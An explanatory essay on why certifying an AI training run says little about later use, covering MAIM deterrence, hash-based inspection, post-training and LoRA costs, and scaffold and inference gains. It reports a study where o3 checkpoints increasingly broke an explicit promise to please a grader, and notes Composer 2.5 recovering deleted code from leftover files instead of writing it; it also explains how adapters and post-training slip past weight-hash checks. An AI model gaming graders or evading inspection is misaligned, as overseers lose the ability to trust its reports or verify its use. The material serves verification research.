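# How a verified AI model's use can change after inspection, through post-training and internal deployment

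## What does certifying a training run establish, and what does it leave open?

An AI training run is the long computation that turns an untrained neural network into a working model. To certify a run, outside inspectors examine how many chips it used, how long it took and what data it used, then accept or reject the developer's account. When two states each fear that the other is building an AI system strong enough to overturn the balance of power, a finding that a large run was meant for commercial products rather than a bid for dominance could keep one state from attacking the other's data centers.

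The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification broadly, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It lists claims about AI that a party might want to check, with separate entries for the properties of a training run and the uses of a system once it is running. A developer can satisfy inspectors about how it trained a model and later use the model in a way that would alarm them.

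### From pre-training to internal use

A neural network consists of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights, and the developer can store, copy and move the finished set as a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lays out the stages of development in order but notes that they overlap in practice.

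Pre-training begins once the developer has collected and cleaned its data. The network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and its weights change as it learns the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet adapted to a particular task.

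Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples from one domain, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Both methods change the weights. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model does what they want.

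Inference means running the model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. It happens when a person asks a chatbot to plan a trip, or when a company has a model work on a programming problem all night. Newer "reasoning" models use more computing power for inference because they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other copies of itself to work with. It lets a model that only produces text plan ahead and act on a computer, again without changing the weights.

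Deployment makes the resulting system available for use, either by customers or only within the developer's own organisation, which is called internal deployment. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. Such a company could use its best model for research on the next one. The most extreme form of this use is an automated AI researcher, a system of AI agents that carries out AI research tasks with little or no human help.

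In this reference, a training-run inspection ends when pre-training ends. Once the inspectors have accepted the run as commercial, the base model becomes a certified model. An agreement could keep the inspectors on site for longer, but there are good reasons to start with pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates it as highly compute-intensive and post-training as only moderately so. Large amounts of computing are hard to hide because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, they need big physical clusters, which outsiders can monitor more easily than data or algorithms. But the safety report also says that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more pre-training. The inspectors would therefore leave before a growing share of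 the improvements is made.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known deterrence proposal that gives inspection a role is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed it in March 2025. They argue that a state that pulls far ahead in AI may gain a lasting monopoly on power if it keeps control of its systems, and that the systems themselves may threaten everyone if it loses control. Because either outcome puts rivals' survival at stake, they expect the rivals to disable the project rather than wait.

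States have many ways to sabotage a rival's AI project. Spies can steal details of the project, insiders can tamper with weights or training data, hackers can attack the cooling or power supply, and in the worst case missiles can hit the data center. Data centers are difficult to defend, and burying them is slow and expensive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a standoff between states exists by default, without a treaty, because any state that seeks a monopoly must expect sabotage before it achieves one.

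The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM works by preemption, not retaliation: a state sabotages a rival's project when it perceives an imminent threat. This depends on states perceiving threats accurately. A state that mistakes an ordinary data center for a bid for dominance may strike it needlessly, and critics doubt that rivals can see each other's projects well enough to judge the threat (see *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* in AI Frontiers).

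Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss how to maintain the regime while avoiding needless attacks. They say states should agree on a ladder of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and should refrain from fortifying their data centers. They also recommend putting large data centers in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, to keep cities out of the crossfire if someone attacked an AI facility. Remote siting limits the harm from an attack but gives a rival no information about what the chips are doing.

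The paper proposes transparency, with the threat of sabotage giving states leverage to demand inspections. States would then not have to rely on espionage alone to decide whether an attack is justified. Coordination would also lower the risk that someone disables a data center that only runs AI services for consumers. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed flights over a country's territory helped to show that it was not hiding missile deployments. Its discussion of transparency does not explain how an inspector would distinguish an acceptable project from a destabilising one, and it includes no compute threshold or list of permitted uses.

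Their most specific idea, which they call speculative but increasingly plausible, is to have AI systems do the inspecting. An AI verifier would analyse code and commands inside the facility and issue a short report or just a verdict on compliance. Ideally the other side would learn only whether the facility is "creating new destabilizing models". An AI is better suited to this than a human inspector, who might pick up secrets and leak them. They expect the method to help in the far future too, when AI development may need less computing or less centralisation.

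So the proposal includes no certificate for an individual training run. Such a certificate is one way to separate acceptable projects from destabilising ones in practice, and I suspect it attracts people because a training run has a beginning, an end and a size. But MAIM's defenders most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja describe as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted kind. Their clear case for sabotage is a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI on its own. Such a fleet consists of models running inference, with a scaffold, in internal deployment. It would presumably lead to new training runs, but inspectors could examine those only after much of the research behind them had happened.

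### An illustrative model and its training cost

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It trains the model in a declared data center, which its state has reported to the other parties and opened to agreed checks, and inspectors certify the run as commercial. Tokens are the word fragments that developers split text into. Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and the active ones are those used to process any given token.

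The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations on real numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help companies to work out whether they cross the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, give a common approximation:

training cost ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from counting. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and this costs roughly twice as much, another four. For the example:

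6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission states the rule for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so it counts total parameters. For the many large models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the number of active parameters gives a better estimate of training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was pre-trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. The rule yields about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters, a little less than the example, and about 3.1 × 10^26 with total parameters, some 33 times as much. An agreement that set limits in FLOP would have to specify which count to use.

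Inspectors could also estimate the total number of operations from the hardware. The Commission's other method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reach. Its calculation for one model assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, training the example model takes about 6.7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for four weeks. If the declared model and the observed chip-time imply roughly the same total, the developer is very unlikely to have trained a model several times larger in that run.

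The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. For this run, that margin is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to pre-train a second model with 30 billion parameters on the same 20 trillion tokens. This is acceptable to regulators who want to know whether a company falls under a law, but rivals deciding whether to sabotage each other would probably want a narrower margin.

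### A past process and a fixed file

Suppose the inspectors made no mistakes. They know that a run of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP took place in a particular building, on the declared data, and they know which file it produced. They can identify that file by its hash, a short string calculated from the weights that in practice changes if even one weight changes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could re-run parts of the training and compare the hash of the weights at the end of the verified run with the hash of the weights in use later. If the hashes match, the inspectors can connect the model in use to its verified training run.

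If the developer post-trains the model after certification, the weights change and the hash no longer matches. The certificate remains accurate for the original weights, but those may no longer be in use. Mismatches would be too common to serve as an alarm, because a base model is rarely a finished product and nearly every commercial developer will post-train it. DeepSeek, for example, put V4-Pro through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to produce specialists in separate domains, and then trained a single model to combine their skills. These steps are ordinary product development, and any of them would break the match.

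If the developer instead leaves the weights alone and changes the scaffold, the amount of inference or the task, the hash still matches. The example model could answer customers' questions one week and run as thousands of research agents the next, from the same file. An inspector who checked only the hash would correctly report in both weeks that the certified model was running.

Certifying a training run as "commercial" is also difficult because the label depends on the developer's intentions at the time. Inspectors can examine who paid for the run, what data it used and what the developer planned to sell, but even an honest developer's plans can change with a new owner, a government order or news of a rival's progress. Inspectors cannot settle the question by studying the model's weights either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that current techniques for understanding the inner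 workings of frontier systems cannot reliably verify those workings to other parties. Even perfect techniques would not rule out a change of use, because a model that writes good software for customers can also write software for AI research.

Watching the developer's public products does not help much either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that checks through public websites and programming interfaces would miss large non-public deployments, including unsafe research and development. Its goal is therefore to verify rules on large-scale deployment as well as development.

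The certificate still gives later inspectors a baseline. In the example, it establishes how many parameters the model in a specific file has and how much data and computing went into training it. Without the first inspection, a later inspector who wanted to know how much the developer had since changed the model would have only the developer's word for where it started.

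## How much can further training change a certified model, and what does it cost?

Pre-training the example model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Any further training starts from the file this run produced, so the developer does not need to repeat the run. The extra compute depends mainly on the number of tokens and the training method.

### Fine-tuning on examples

For supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts and pairs each one with a desired response. A programming example might pair a bug report with the corrected code. The training software runs each example through the model, measures how likely the model was to produce the desired response, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that response more likely. Pre-training uses the same calculation on far more text. Fine-tuning produces a new weights file of the same size, with slightly different numbers.

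Since the calculation is the same, so is the rule for its cost. For 1 billion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

The fine-tuning takes 1/20,000 of the compute used for pre-training. Suppose the developer has about 1,000 H100 chips that together perform 4 × 10^17 useful operations per second, or 40% of their peak. The fine-tuning then takes 25 minutes, whereas pre-training would take 347 days on the same chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning costs about $830.

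A billion tokens is a substantial dataset, equal to 100,000 worked examples of 10,000 tokens each. Developers often train on the data more than once, and each pass adds to the cost. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's first widely used reasoning model, describes fine-tuning the base model for two to three passes. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples to give them some of R1's ability to reason. But fine-tuning works by imitation, so it needs a person or a stronger model that can write good examples.

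### Low-rank adaptation

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves these matrices alone and trains a small correction to each:

W' = W + γBA

Here W is an original matrix, B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. B then has 10,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 10,000 columns, where r is the rank. B and A together hold 20,000 numbers at rank 1 and 640,000 at rank 32. Training produces a small file of corrections, called an adapter, which the developer loads alongside the original model.

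*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning. In ordinary training, half of the backward pass computes how each matrix should change. LoRA does this only for the thin matrices, not the big ones. The six in the compute rule therefore becomes roughly four, and the billion-token job falls to about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 17 minutes.

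The saving in memory matters more. Full fine-tuning has to store extra numbers for every weight during training, and Thinking Machines estimates that this takes around ten times as much hardware as running the model. LoRA takes only slightly more hardware than running the model. A company with enough chips to serve a model to customers therefore has nearly enough to fine-tune it with LoRA.

Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, using openly available Llama and Qwen models. LoRA did just as well on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as it was applied to all the layers of the network. It learned less efficiently on datasets that exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning.

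The proposed explanation for the last result is that reinforcement learning provides very little information. The common methods give the model one score per attempt, which amounts to roughly one bit, even if the attempt contains thousands of tokens. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so it could absorb around 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for that 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million adjustable numbers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1 made without worked examples, on 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce the result, but the reinforcement learning experiments behind this prediction used only small models and mathematics.

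LoRA also complicates the check described in the previous section. The original weights do not change, so their hash still matches the certificate even when an adapter changes how the model behaves. One server can keep many adapters in memory and apply different ones to different requests, so an inspector would have to know about every adapter as well as the original weights.

### Reinforcement learning

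In reinforcement learning the developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring the attempts, but no model answers. Training repeats the same cycle thousands of times:

1. The current model makes several attempts, or rollouts, at each task in a batch.
2. A grader scores each rollout, for example by running tests on the code it produced.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for that task.
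4. It changes the weights so that rollouts with above-average scores become more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.
5. The updated model makes the next batch of rollouts.

Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and solves it four times, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average score is 0.25, so training reinforces each success with a strength of 0.75 and discourages each failure with a strength of 0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

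Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes the usual six, so the total is about 8 × parameters × tokens. For the example model, 10 billion rollout tokens require 8 × 10^21 FLOP and 1 trillion require 8 × 10^23, about 7% of pre-training compute. A trillion tokens could be 10 million rollouts of 100,000 tokens each.

| Training of the example model | FLOP | Share of pre-training | Time on about 1,000 chips |
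|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on 1 billion tokens | 4 × 10^20 | 0.003% | 17 minutes |
| Full fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10^20 | 0.005% | 25 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning on 10 billion tokens | 8 × 10^21 | 0.07% | 5.6 hours |
| Reinforcement learning on 1 trillion tokens | 8 × 10^23 | 7% | 23 days |
| Original pre-training | 1.2 × 10^25 | 100% | 347 days |

The times in the table all assume that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. This is somewhat optimistic for fine-tuning and very optimistic for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes 15–35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning. At 5–20%, the trillion-token run would take 1,000 chips between 47 and 187 days.

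Most of the difference comes from generation. A model generates a rollout one token at a time, and the chips have to read its weights from memory again at each step, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. During training, they can process a whole text at once.

Rollouts also differ in length, and a simple system sits partly idle until the slowest one finishes. To reduce this waste, developers split the chips into generators, which produce rollouts continuously, and trainers, which update the weights and send them to the generators. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared two such arrangements. The one that sends new weights to the generators in the middle of their rollouts reached about the same final performance as the other with less computing.

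When the task is to write software, the model also has to wait for programs to start, tests to run and files to load. That work runs on ordinary processors and adds nothing to the FLOP count.

### What DeepSeek paid for R1

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed training costs. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1-Zero took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. R1 took the same chips about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours, and preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. The total of 147,000 chip-hours comes to $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

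Newspapers, including CTV News, reported $294,000 as the cost of training R1. But DeepSeek started from the base model of its earlier V3, whose pre-training Epoch AI puts at about 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million. The $294,000 therefore leaves out roughly 95% of the computing that went into R1. It is still the right figure for a certified model, because the developer has already paid for the base model by the time the inspectors leave.

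DeepSeek used 5.5% of the original chip-hours to greatly improve some abilities. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, while V3 solved 39.2%. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, R1 had a rating of 2029 and V3 had 1134. V3 had also been post-trained from the same base model, so R1's gain over that base was presumably larger.

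Other abilities changed much less. On a test of fixing bugs in real software projects, the score rose from 42.0% to 49.2%, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the small gain to a shortage of suitable training tasks in software engineering. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the score rose from 24.9% to 30.1%, and one measure of instruction-following fell slightly. Contest mathematics and programming were cheap to improve because their answers are easy to check and the base model already had much of the relevant knowledge.

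R1 also shows how far a real run can fall below the speeds in the table. R1 and V3 use 37 billion parameters for each token. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the rule gives about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At peak speed, 101,000 H800 hours would supply more than 20 times as many operations. An estimate of chip-hours based on the rollouts alone could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

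### How far the gains go

One might suppose that a developer could keep adding reinforcement learning and keep getting a better model. Khatri and colleagues tested how the gains grow with computing in a series of experiments that used more than 400,000 chip-hours in all. Their longest run took 100,000 hours, on a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that the pass rate on new problems of the same kind as the training problems follows an S-shaped curve:

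R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling and C is the amount of computing used. C_mid is the computing needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B equal to 2, close to the value for the paper's best method, 90% of the gain takes three times C_mid and 99% takes ten times C_mid.

The curve was regular enough that the second half of a run could be predicted from the first. This would help a developer judge early whether a long run was worth the money.

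But the ceiling can move. Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve to a fixed model and fixed training data. Letting the model write longer rollouts raised the ceiling, and so did using larger batches. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. This last finding gives some support to certificates, because it means the base model's size still limits what later training can do. But inspectors could not calculate that limit from the pre-training record alone, since it depends on methods and tasks that the developer may not have chosen yet.

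The philosopher Toby Ord argues more generally that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of computing. He estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more computing when the model answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that there are very few data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Both points seem fair. The published curves cover a few models and mostly mathematics, so they are weak evidence for a law about all post-training.

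OpenAI tested worst cases more directly. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, its researchers trained the model further to see how dangerous it could become in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods and an assumed budget of at least a million dollars, the model remained less capable overall than o3, another OpenAI model of the time, and below the level OpenAI calls "High" capability. OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and also concluded that the model did not reach "High", according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

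So gpt-oss did not surpass a stronger model, even with a budget more than three times what DeepSeek spent on R1. But it had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and probably had less left to gain than a fresh base model would. Wallace and colleagues also left out AI self-improvement, the ability that matters most for deterrence, because they thought the model was far from a high level and incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it much closer.

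### When post-training becomes most of the work

Post-training used to be a small part of the cost of training a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $200 million pre-training GPT-4.5 and about $2 million post-training it. The methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, made post-training more important. Epoch also estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. A pre-training run that looks modest to inspectors by older standards can therefore produce a base model that later rivals much larger ones.

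Developers then began to use more computing power for the later stage. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* says that Elon Musk's xAI reported the same increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. xAI says it used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips, for this training. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* reports that xAI ran the training at the scale of pre-training, with changes that made it six times more efficient.

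These statements do not include a FLOP total or a running time, so nobody can calculate an exact share from them. For the example model, reinforcement learning as large as the pre-training would mean about 15 trillion rollout tokens. If the work spread perfectly over all the chips, a cluster the size of Colossus could finish the trillion-token run in six hours to a day, so an inspector who visited once a month could easily miss it.

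The clearest example from 2026 is Cursor, a programming-tool company that built its Composer 2 model by retraining Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters (32 billion active) from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot said publicly that Cursor did this under a commercial partnership (quoted in Willison 2026). Because one company pre-trained the model and another retrained it, a certificate for Kimi's original training run would have contained no information about Cursor's plans.

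Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor first continued the pre-training on a large collection of text that was mostly code. This reference counts that step as post-training because it happens after the original run, but the process is the same, and so is the rule for calculating its compute. Another trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the example model, or 5% of the compute used in its first run. In trials on a smaller model, Cursor found that more of this training led to better results from the reinforcement learning that followed. Cursor then trained Composer 2 with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in copies of the software environment that its customers use.

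Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, which draws on real work by its engineers, up from Kimi's 36.0%. GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models available at the time, scored 63.9%. Cursor wrote the test and designed the training to resemble the same kind of work, so some of the gain surely reflects that similarity. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On a public test of bug-fixing, Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Moonshot's own figure for Kimi was 73.0%, so the improvement there may be close to nothing.

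Cursor let the model try each problem several times and counted only the best attempt. Reinforcement learning raised that score too, which suggests that the training brought some new problems within reach. This is some evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that reinforcement learning only makes a model pick more reliably from solutions it could already find.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the company trained its next version, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi file, but for longer and with 25 times as many artificial tasks. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it came third on a coding index run by Artificial Analysis. That ranking is better evidence than Cursor's own benchmark because Artificial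 Analysis is an independent testing firm.

Cursor says 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% is Kimi's original training, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute to change the model as Moonshot used to make it. At the same ratio, further training of the example model would take about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at the optimistic speed in the table, that would take 20,000 chips more than three months.

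A run of that size can be spread over several sites. Composer 2's training chips were in three regions, and the clusters that generated its rollouts were spread across the United States and Europe. Each round of training changed the weights so little that Cursor could compress the update to a few gigabytes and send it through ordinary cloud storage. Pre-training is much harder to split up this way because the chips have to exchange far more data. Cursor has also trained Composer on customers' reactions and released improved versions several times a day. A service that a commercial certificate was meant to permit can therefore also supply training data.

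Cursor is now training its next model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. It evidently expects a new, larger base model to give better results than training Kimi further would.

### Changes in what a model tends to do

Training can also change how a model uses the abilities it has. Inspectors who fear a loss of control might want to test a model's behaviour before they certify it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's tendency to do what it believes the grader will reward, rather than what its developers want, developed during a single training run. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, which in this run included no safety training.

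The researchers made two copies of each version and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value finishing the task. Both copies then received a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

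The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, Højmark and colleagues found that the model sided more with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some sets than in others. When neither authority in a pair was a grader, the model's preference between them changed little.

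The study shows that a behavioural test can go out of date during a training run that nobody meant to affect honesty. It does not show that the released o3 breaks promises this often, since developers normally add safety training and the beliefs here were artificial. A model that pursues good grades and a model that pursues what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so a good result in an inspector's test could come from either. Fine-tuning on documents, the cheaper kind of training, produced the gap between 87% and 9%.

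### Which changes are cheap

Further training can change a model's style, format and tendencies, or teach it narrow skills from good examples, in minutes or hours on 1,000 chips. Large gains in mathematics and contest programming also take little computing when the base model is strong, as DeepSeek's training costs show. Even the trillion-token run on the example model would cost only about $1.1 million at the speeds in the table, and perhaps two to eight times that at realistic speeds. It would use about 1% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data center for a few weeks or months. Its 8 × 10^23 FLOP is less than a quarter of the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in estimates of training compute.

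Further training is more expensive once other costs are counted. DeepSeek's total leaves out the trials it ran on a smaller model first. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used only a quarter of their chip-hours, and most of the rest went to experiments to find out what worked. A developer also needs skilled engineers, tens of thousands of good tasks and graders that the model cannot fool. During the training of Composer 2.5, the model sometimes recovered deleted code from leftover files instead of writing it, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch this. Such costs would deter a small company but would hardly stop a government that believed it was in a race for dominance. They also do not show up in a data center's power use.

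Broad improvement in long, difficult work can take much more compute. Cursor needed several times the original compute to bring an open model close to the best programming systems of the day. If inspectors were still counting chip-hours, they would be unlikely to miss a similar run on the example model. AI research is probably closer to this case than to contest mathematics, because projects last for weeks and good results are hard to score automatically. A developer that starts from a weak certified model would therefore probably need a large run to turn it into a capable researcher. If the certified model is already good at long programming projects, the remaining training could be small enough to pass for product development.

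## How much can a scaffold and more inference change the model without training?

A developer can change what a finished model achieves without altering the weights file or its hash. The developer can run the same weights for longer, run them many times, connect them to tools or have several copies work together.

The developer's main cost for these gains is inference. Generating a million tokens with the example model takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. An H100 chip running at 10% of its peak speed would take 34 minutes to do this, which would cost about $1.10 at $2 per chip-hour.

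### Longer reasoning

The simplest way to use more inference is to let the model write more before it answers. It can then break a problem into parts, notice a mistake and try another approach. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a newer open model, describes an effort setting from 1 to 100 that controls how much the model writes. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek deducted points for long reasoning, but fewer when the prompt specified higher effort. Customers can choose between three effort levels, which all use the same weights.

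Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased output tokens about 2.5-fold. The average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3%, and the score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 66.0% to 74.2%. Most of the improvement came early in this range, and settings between 60 and 80 reached most of the maximum setting's accuracy with less than half its tokens.

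Longer reasoning helps little when the model needs a fact that it lacks and cannot work out. The model also has to be able to use the extra reasoning, and DeepSeek trained this one to do so. A base model would probably gain much less, so a developer would normally post-train a certified model before raising its inference budget.

### Many attempts

A developer can also run the model on the same problem many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

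1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, which real ones are not, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time would have a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. The developer would still have to find the right answer among the 50, which it can do by running tests on code or using a proof checker in mathematics. If it can't tell the answers apart and picks one at random, the success rate is still 5%. Taking the most common answer helps only if the right answer comes up at least as often as any single wrong one. More attempts also don't help with a problem the model can never solve.

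*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared one long attempt at each task with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. A task counted as solved if any of the ten attempts was right. With ten attempts, the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, rose from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, which tests responses to medical questions, it rose from 50% to 78%. On three benchmarks where the model works with files and programs, it rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points, presumably because a short attempt often ends before the work is done.

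These figures apply only if someone can recognise the best answer. The benchmark's grader can, but a doctor choosing among ten conflicting answers may not be able to. In another experiment, the researchers let models resubmit answers and told some of them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it.

### Tools, memory and the choice of scaffold

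A scaffold sends the model its task, runs the commands the model writes, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. This lets the model look up facts it never learned and run a program instead of doing arithmetic in words. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 63.9% with them.

The scaffold also has to manage memory, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. McFadyen and colleagues used a scaffold that replaced earlier steps with a model-written summary whenever the text grew past 130,000 tokens. This allowed runs of up to 30 million tokens. The developer pays for the tokens the model reads and writes, and for engineers to build the scaffold. A bad summary or a badly designed tool can waste the rest of the budget.

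DeepSeek tested one set of weights at maximum effort in eight scaffold configurations. Scores on DeepSWE ranged from 65.5% to 74.2%, so the choice of scaffold changed the score about as much as raising effort from 25 to 100. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects similar cases and reports that Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points on a bug-fixing benchmark when xAI's own scaffold replaced a public one.

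Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, gives some support for this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on software tasks depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted the same pattern before running a controlled comparison, but did not find it when he tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general office-assistant tasks. The largest gap between scaffolds, 28 points, was for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study.

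That figure leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the difference. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only about 5 points. Scaffolds also matter less for some kinds of work. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold had a modest effect on quality in investment-banking tasks and a large effect on running time.

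### Teams of agents

In DeepSeek's team mode, a lead agent creates other agents and gives each a part of the job. They edit one shared copy of the code, message each other and track the work on a shared task board. On ProgramBench, teams succeeded in 30.0% of attempts within eight hours, while single agents succeeded in 20.4%. On a harder benchmark with a 20-hour limit, teams scored 32.9% and single agents scored 28.2%.

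DeepSeek gave both arrangements the same amount of time, but not the same number of tokens. A team can use tokens in parallel, so some of its advantage may come from using more of them. The gain also depends on whether agents can do parts of the work separately. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to reward delegation and communication, so the scaffold alone did not produce these results.

### Converting the gains into training compute

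Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such improvements on a common scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score using some technique, and a model without the technique would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

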